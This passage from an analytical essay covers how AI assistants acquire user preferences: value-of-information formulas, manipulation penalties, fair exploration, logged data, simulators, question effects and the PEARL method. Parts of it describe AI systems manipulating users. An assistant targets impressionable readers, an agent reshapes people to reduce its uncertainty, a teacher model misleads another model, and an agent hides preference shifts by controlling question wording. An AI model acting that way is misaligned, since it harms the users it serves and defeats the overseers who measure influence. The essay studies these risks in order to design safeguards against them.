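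expected sum of gains from knowing m in future tasks − a × asking cost − b × disclosure risk,

where a and b are weights. The asking cost represents the user's effort, and the disclosure risk reflects how sensitive the answer is. The agent estimates the gains by comparing the option it would choose for a typical task before and after hearing the answer, and multiplies by how often it expects such tasks to arise. It then asks the questions with the highest net value for their cost, within a budget for each interaction.

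The paper illustrates the idea with a seat preference. Asking about it subtracts 0.15 in value, and knowing it adds 0.05 to each flight booking. An agent that considers only the current booking would take a net loss of 0.10 by asking, so it never asks, however many flights the person takes. Over four bookings, knowing the preference adds 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 lost by asking.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of simulated users with hidden preferences, each of whom gave the agent up to 20 tasks. Of the missing preferences that were worth learning and that the agent was able to ask about, 34.4% were like the seat preference, worth a question only because they would be used repeatedly. An agent that counted only a question's benefit to the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences (10 of 198), while Active Preference Acquisition learned 80.3%.

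A higher share isn't necessarily better, though. A planner that knew the hidden answers and all the future tasks acquired only 44.9% of these preferences and served the users better, so the new method was asking too much. Among the 120 users who had at least one such preference, the new method scored 13.73 over 20 tasks after subtracting costs, a modest improvement on the 13.46 from valuing the current task alone. Over ten tasks for all 180 test users, asking about everything scored 4.92 after costs, while asking nothing scored 6.29.

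Active Preference Acquisition counts each benefit once and gives no credit, so it makes the same comparison as full charging but over a longer horizon. But its costs cover only effort and disclosure. If a question can change what the user wants, the formula needs another term, − λ × expected shift. Suppose this term subtracts 0.08 in the seat example. The total cost would then be 0.23, and the question would need five future uses instead of four to be worthwhile. The benchmark charges the asking cost even if the user refuses to answer. A designer should treat the shift the same way, because a user who refuses has still heard the question.

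The gains must also be measured carefully. The benchmark scores every task against a fixed hidden profile. With a real person, a leading question might create a preference that is easier to satisfy, and if the agent scored later tasks by that new preference, the change would look like a benefit of asking. The designer can avoid this by scoring the gains by what the user would have wanted under the baseline. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may drift after the agent has learned them, which would reduce how often an answer is useful.

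### Knowledge that helps someone manipulate

Learning how a person's preferences change is useful both for protecting them and for exploiting them. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of impressionable reader, each most easily moved by a different sort of article. Identifying a reader's exact kind yields two bits on average. One bit is whether the reader is impressionable, which determines the right feed. The other is which articles would move an impressionable reader furthest, which doesn't affect the choice of feed and is mainly useful to someone who wants to move the reader. A credit of 5 for every bit about the user would reward both equally.

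By contrast, an assistant that calculates the value of information with the penalty in force assigns no value to knowing which articles move people most. At λ = 8 it has no plan in which moving the reader is worthwhile, so it gains nothing from knowing how. This is a good reason to prefer the comparison over the credit, but it holds only if the penalty is high enough. With a low λ, or in a business that earns more from shifted users, the same calculation would give that knowledge a positive value, and the assistant might use it to target vulnerable users, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

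The designer can also limit what the agent tries to find out. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, warn that an agent may be very efficient at collecting "immaterial information". In their method, the agent chooses a learning target by minimising

bits needed + β × performance lost by aiming at that target,

where β sets how much performance matters. Their purpose is to save time and data in complicated environments, but the method would suit the reading assistant for another reason. The target "which feed should this reader get?" needs one bit and loses no performance, so the assistant has no reason to go after the other. This doesn't make the remaining bit safe, however. A list of the readers who get the familiar feed is also a list of impressionable readers, and someone else in the company could use it for another purpose. The designer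 has to control access to the record as well as what goes into it.

Crediting an agent for reducing its uncertainty creates another problem, because the agent can become certain about people by changing them. If half of an assistant's readers prefer politics and half prefer science, it can either ask each reader which they prefer or turn every science reader into a politics reader. Either way, its uncertainty about what a reader wants falls from one bit to zero, and it earns the same credit.

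Wan and colleagues saw something similar. In one version, they rewarded the teacher whenever the second model became more certain of the pupil's preference, whether or not its guess was right. The teacher went on giving hands-on lessons to a pupil who had said they preferred stories. The researchers describe this as "controlling behavior", in which the teacher tries to convince the second model that every pupil is of one type. Their pupils had fixed types, so the teacher could mislead the second model but couldn't change the pupil. A system talking to real people might mislead the model or change the person. Wan and colleagues recommend rewarding only guesses that match the pupil's true type. For a probe, the true type would have to be the user's type before the probe began, which is hard to know outside a simulation.

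It is similarly hard to tell whether a recommender has discovered an interest or created it. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on a commercial platform with billions of users. One method multiplies the recommender's reward by a constant when a recommendation reveals an interest that the system hadn't identified. An item that the user ignores generates no reward to multiply, so the recommender can't earn the bonus with items that are merely surprising. This is an improvement on a flat credit per bit, but a new interest counts the same whether the user always had it or the recommendations produced it. The researchers judge long-term experience partly by how many casual users become core users, and a recommender that changed people's tastes to suit the platform could also raise that number.

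### Probing one user for another's benefit

Suppose that probing one reader, Mira, also reveals the type of another, Tom. With ten weeks left, an assistant that counts the benefit to both will run the probe, because the information is worth 30 points and the average loss is still 17. On average, Mira gains 15 points from better feeds and loses 17, so she is 2 points worse off. Tom gains 15 without losing anything. If both are impressionable, Mira loses 25 points and neither gains anything.

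Researchers who study exploration have long recognised this imbalance. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a burden that a system's future users impose on its current one. The system passes over the option that looks best for the current user only to benefit later users. They also prove that if users and options vary enough, a system can do almost as well by always choosing what looks best, because it then learns enough from ordinary service. The reading assistant can't rely on this at λ = 8, where the familiar feed looks best but showing it reveals nothing about who is impressionable.

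The burden may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, consider a system that must try an option several times to confirm that it is poor for two groups. Each trial causes a smaller loss for one group than for the other. The policy with the smallest total loss tries the option only on the group that loses less, while the other group benefits from the results without bearing any of the loss. They prove that policies which minimise total loss are unfair in this way under broad conditions.

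The proposed remedy comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The system should maximise the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains, where each gain is measured against what the group could have achieved alone. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this rules out any arrangement that leaves a group with no gain.

Under the bargaining rule, the assistant would toss a coin to decide which of the two readers to probe, giving each an expected gain of 6.5. Suppose Mira is slightly harder to influence than Tom, so that the penalty for probing her is 15 and the penalty for probing him is still 17. An assistant that maximised the total gain would always probe Mira, so she would gain nothing and Tom would gain 15. Under the bargaining rule, it would probe Mira 56% of the time, and the expected gains would be 6.6 for her and 7.5 for him. The total would fall from 15 to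 14.1, which seems a small reduction. Baek and Farias likewise found only a small increase in total loss when they tested their method on records of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people.

A lottery gives every reader the same chance of being influenced, but the reader who loses is still influenced. Even when the risk is shared fairly, there still needs to be a limit on how much the assistant may influence any one person.

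If users can refuse, few will choose to explore for the benefit of strangers. Microsoft Research's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they'd really rather exploit)* describes this problem for hotels and products, where the explorer risks a bad experience and the benefit goes to people who come later. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, surveys a way to encourage exploration without payment. The system has the results of earlier visits and the newcomer doesn't, so it can recommend an option without revealing whether those results show the option is good or the recommendation is meant to test it.

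*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example from which the effect of withholding information can be calculated. One restaurant is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Another is worth 1 with a probability of 40% and otherwise 0. The first visitor picks the restaurant with the better average, 0.5 against 0.4. If the system publishes the result and it is above 0.4, nobody will ever try the other restaurant. Suppose instead that the system withholds the result and recommends the untried restaurant whenever the result was below 0.8. A second visitor who gets this recommendation can infer only that the tried restaurant is worth 0.4 on average, the same as the untried one, and so has no reason to refuse. Withholding the result doubles the chance that the second visitor tries the untried restaurant, from 40%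 to 80%, but it sometimes steers them away from a restaurant already found to be worth 0.7.

The method depends on users having no other source of information. If half of the visitors have privately heard how earlier visits went, and the system can't tell which half, some will ignore the recommendation. Chakarov and colleagues show that in this example the system can't explore enough if it only makes recommendations that every visitor would accept. It can still succeed here by sending other kinds of message, but the researchers also construct cases in which no message works.

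Even where this approach succeeds, it wouldn't justify probing Mira for Tom's sake. The visitors know the system's policy and lose nothing on average by going along with it, while Mira expects to lose 2 points. A bad recommendation also gives a visitor only one poor meal, not a change in what they like. And the system has to withhold information, whereas a user can't validly consent to a probe without being told what may change. A designer could instead offer Mira and Tom the coin toss openly, since both expect to gain from it. If they decline, the assistant should count only the benefit to the reader it would probe, which is 15 at ten weeks, too little to justify probing them.

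## Learning from records, simulated users and questions instead

If the assistant can learn enough without probing its users, it matters less whether the designer penalises, exempts or rewards a probe. The assistant could use records of how earlier users responded, practise on simulated users built from such records, or simply ask the user. It would learn different things from each of these substitutes, and none is entirely free of influence.

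| Source | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Whose preferences shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | How people responded to what a system showed them | Responses to anything the system never showed | Earlier users' |
| Simulated users | The likely results of many policies, without trying them on people | Anything missing from the records behind the simulator | Earlier users' |
| Questions | What the user wants now and would agree to | How the user would change, unless they can predict it themselves | The current user's, usually slightly |

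Even imperfect records can be very useful. Suppose past reading habits predict a new reader's type correctly 80% of the time. The reading assistant can then give the varied feed to readers marked as resilient and the familiar feed to the rest, starting in the first week. After the penalty at λ = 8, this plan earns 62.7 points over eleven weeks, compared with 55 for the familiar feed alone and 53 for the plan that includes the probe. Some impressionable readers get the varied feed by mistake, so the average shift is 1.1 units, but the probe would have caused a shift of 2 units.

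The records also make a later probe less worthwhile. Under full charging, a probe is now worth running only if at least 14 weeks follow it for a reader marked as resilient, or 37 for one marked as impressionable. Without the records, the minimum was 12 weeks.

### What past records leave out

A log shows how people responded to what they saw, so it contains direct evidence of what a week of one-sided articles does only if some earlier readers spent a week on them. In that case, somebody has already run the probe on those readers, probably without a penalty.

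The most informative logs come from systems that varied their content at random. If a recommender gave one-sided articles only to readers who already wanted them, its log would show that these readers had one-sided tastes, but not whether the articles had caused those tastes. Random variation makes it possible to tell, so the best records, like the log behind Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, tend to come from deliberate experiments.

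Reusing such a log doesn't influence anyone further, so penalising the new assistant for it would protect nobody. The penalty has to apply when a company collects the data.

Even then, a penalty may not prevent much. Probing 1,000 readers to build the log would lose 17,000 points in total, while a million later readers would gain 7.7 points each. A rule that adds up gains across users would easily allow this, just as it allowed probing Mira for Tom's benefit.

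Records also go out of date. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) measured the effect in *PEARL*, using ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. They trained a model on half of each person's ratings, then simulated a change of taste by inverting some people's ratings, so that a favourite response became the least liked. When a quarter of the users had changed, a model that received no further updates averaged a rating of 0.604 on a scale from 0 to 1. When three-quarters had changed, it averaged 0.480, below the 0.537 from choosing at random.

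Few people's tastes reverse so completely, but a smaller drop in the records' accuracy can also do damage. If the records were right only 60% of the time for new readers and the reading assistant still trusted them, it would average 4.9 points a week, slightly less than if it had ignored them. It would also shift readers by an average of 2.2 units over eleven weeks, more than the probe plan does.

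### Simulated users and the need for influence data

A simulator lets an assistant try thousands of policies without influencing anybody, but it can't supply facts that its records lack. Suppose the reading assistant's simulator has learned only from records of the two ordinary feeds, in which resilient readers never shift and impressionable ones shift by at most 1 unit a week. If the simulator treats one-sided articles like varied ones, it predicts an average shift of 0.5 units from the probe, when the true figure is 2. The assistant then expects to lose 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5 points by probing and to gain 15, so it runs the probe on real readers. With the true figure, it would expect to lose 17 points and would not run the probe.

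A designer could have a language model play the user, relying on what the model learned from its training text. This is a weak substitute so far, because the models that Shen and colleagues tested predicted individual changes of belief poorly.

These gaps lead to a broader objection to models of influence. To predict what would manipulate people, a model needs examples of manipulation and its effects, and for many kinds of belief no such records exist. To collect them, a designer might have to harm people by showing them the material that the penalty is supposed to keep away from them.

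The objection is weaker where varied records already exist. In the 2022 recommender simulation, learning from a varied log worked almost as well as learning from direct contact with users. Large platforms have experimented on their feeds for years, so they presumably have similarly varied logs from real users. Researchers have also measured how deliberate AI persuasion affects political views. To forecast shifts in political opinion, a designer can start from data like these without persuading anyone new.

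However, old records can't cover a new persuasive technique, a more capable model or a subject that nobody has studied, such as how an assistant affects someone's feelings about their marriage. In these cases the objection largely stands. A designer can reduce the exposure by using milder material or recruiting volunteers who accept a limited shift, but then has to extrapolate from mild effects to strong ones, which is how the reading assistant's simulator went wrong.

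### Questions can change the answer

Asking is often enough to learn a user's present tastes, and methods such as Active Preference Acquisition can choose which questions are worth the user's time. Asking about preference dynamics is harder, because people may not know how a week of unusual articles would affect them. Suppose the reading assistant asks whether such articles tend to change the reader's views. If the answer identifies the reader's type 80% of the time, it is worth 7.7 points over eleven weeks, so the question is worthwhile unless asking it shifts readers by almost a whole unit on average.

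Asking about a preference may also help create it. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it when asked, using the wording and the available comparisons, instead of recalling a settled ranking. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that choosing changes later preferences, often making people value the option they took more and the one they rejected less. This happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, which is also when an assistant has the most reason to ask.

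Questions can also affect behaviour, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* gives two examples. Asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the exercise they reported two months later by 12%, and asking people how much alcohol they drank reduced their drinking by 18% a year later.

The average effect is much smaller. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, this means the average person who answered such a question did more of the behaviour than about 59% of those who didn't. Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, found an effect of 0.14 standard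 deviations across 96 studies, and the result depended on the studies' risk of bias.

*Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated review, found even smaller effects. Questionnaires had an effect of 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10), and interviews had no clear effect. The effect was 0.14 for students and 0.05 for everyone else. In a commentary with the same title as the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded that the case for using the effect in public health was "currently limited".

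A single question usually has very little influence, which is reassuring for an assistant that has to ask questions. But these reviews measured behaviour rather than wants, and they don't show what happens when an assistant asks something every day. Wood and colleagues also found larger effects for behaviour that is easy and socially desirable, so asking someone whether they plan to read more serious news could push them slightly towards doing so.

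### Steering the preferences that people express

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change people's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. The training algorithm has to assume a rule by which people turn what they value into a choice, and if they use a different rule, it can infer their values incorrectly. Researchers usually look for a rule that describes people better, but this team tried to make people follow the rule that the algorithm already assumed.

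Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid. The van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, loses points for fuel as it moves, and can collect coins worth one point. Participants then compared pairs of routes, mostly three moves long. Under a rule called partial return, the better route has scored more points so far. Under another, called regret, the better route gives up less of the best possible final score. The rules can give different answers when a route collects a coin while heading away from the destination.

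The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one of the two rules. In one experiment, the screen showed each route's score or regret, without telling people to use it. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. In a follow-up, participants received the same training and then played a new space-themed game. The mildest version changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that "reflects better decision-making".

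The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, followed by a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
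| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant, but neither of the small decreases was. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. They also tested new wording on groups of ten people in a version of the van game with random tunnels. The new wording didn't significantly move people's choices towards either intended rule, but one question made their choices fit a rule it wasn't designed to encourage.

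The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices. More than 430 choices from nine people are weaker evidence than one choice each from 430 people. The researchers also excluded many participants who misunderstood the game or paid too little attention, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment on wording. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well.

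The study shows that people's reports changed, but it doesn't show that their preferences did. The game set what each outcome was worth, and the researchers wanted to change how people turned those values into choices without changing the values themselves. In the training experiment, the final question specified which rule to apply, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far. Some participants also followed a rule they only partly accepted. People trained on partial return matched that rule about 75% of the time but rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7. Those trained on regret matched their rule equally often but rated their agreement at 6.3. Nobody measured what participants wanted afterwards, so the experiments can't rule out a change in preferences either.

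Influencing how people report their preferences can even make the reports more useful. In most of the experiments, an AI that learned from the steered choices performed nearly optimally more often than one that learned from the control group's choices, because the steered choices fitted the algorithm's assumptions better.

The wording of questions, though, could distort the measurements behind a manipulation penalty. New wording alone changed the share of matching choices by about ten percentage points, in a game where everyone had the same goal. If a company changes its questions between the start and end of a probe, it may record a shift in someone whose tastes haven't changed. An agent that controls the wording could also hide a real shift. Someone else should write the questions, keep them the same throughout, and compare the answers with what users choose.

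### Exploring only where predictions fail

If records and questions aren't enough, the assistant can limit how often it explores and with whom. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes an early study of how much exploration people tolerate. More than 600 people looked for a film on an invented streaming service that recommended five at a time. Each group saw a different number of random recommendations, from none to all five. People reported no significant loss of relevance or helpfulness with one or two random films, but with more, their ratings fell and they interacted much less with the recommendations.

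The study measured satisfaction but not whether anyone's taste in films had changed, and people can be satisfied with a probe that changes them. One odd film among five is also easier to ignore than a week of one-sided articles.

The random films in that study took no account of how well the system already knew each person. PEARL, the method that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy propose, explores more with users whose ratings it has been predicting badly. Each time, it chooses the response with the highest value of

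predicted rating + γ × user's recent error × uncertainty about the response,

where γ sets the overall amount of exploration and is 4 in the main experiments. The user's recent error is a running average of how far the predictions have missed, with a weight of 70% on the latest miss and 30% on the previous average.

Suppose the system's predictions of one user's ratings have been off by 0.05, and its uncertainty about an unusual response is 0.1. The response gets a bonus of 4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02, too little to displace a clear favourite. If the user's tastes then change and the next prediction is off by 0.6, the recent error rises to 0.435 and the bonus to 0.174. A surprising error also makes the system less certain about the features involved, but not about the others. So if a user starts to want longer answers, the system doesn't need to test again how formal those answers should be.

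When half of the users' ratings were inverted, the model without updates scored 0.541. A system that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating, but kept learning from the results, reached 0.601, and PEARL reached 0.641. So 60% of PEARL's improvement over the model without updates was possible without deliberate exploration. The available responses differed each time, so the system learned about changed tastes while serving users as usual.

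In a separate simulation with the same ten options every time, the system that didn't explore got stuck at a score of 0.711, while random choice scored 0.776 and PEARL scored 0.848. This fits Raghavan and colleagues' finding that a system has less need to explore when its ordinary service is varied.

PEARL also seems to do little harm where exploration isn't needed. When nobody's tastes changed, it scored 0.681, compared with 0.684 for the system that didn't explore. Most of its advantage over other exploring systems came from the selective loss of confidence, which added 0.025 to the score, on top of the 0.006 gained by scaling exploration to each user's error instead of using a fixed rate.

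This targeting concentrates exploration on people whose preferences are already changing, since that is when predictions fail. These users may benefit, because what the system knew about them is now wrong. But they may also be easier to influence, if their new preferences are still weak or uncertain. The experiments couldn't test whether they are, because the simulated users' tastes changed only when the researchers changed them.

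With real users, the method could lead the system to do most of its probing on the people it influences most. An impressionable reader who shifts by 3 units during a probe becomes harder to predict, so the system explores more with that reader and may cause a further shift. A resilient reader's tastes soon return to normal, so the predictions recover and the exploration stops.

Some users are also hard to predict even when their tastes are stable. The system's recent prediction error for them stays high, so it keeps exploring with them. Yet when half of the users' ratings were inverted, the users who had been hardest to predict beforehand gained almost nothing from PEARL compared with the system that didn't explore. The largest gain, 0.039, went to users the system had previously predicted well.

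A manipulation penalty would correct this only if its forecasts accounted for how easily each user is influenced. In the example above, suppose the unusual response has the same predicted rating as the usual one and incurs a penalty of 0.1 for every user. The penalty stops the assistant from exploring with the well-predicted user, where the bonus is 0.02, but not with the user whose tastes have changed, where the bonus is 0.174. If the assistant expected twice as large a shift in someone whose tastes were already changing, the penalty would be 0.2 and it would not explore with that user either. The designer could also have the assistant ask such users what has changed before it explores, and make it stop if its predictions get worse right after it explores.
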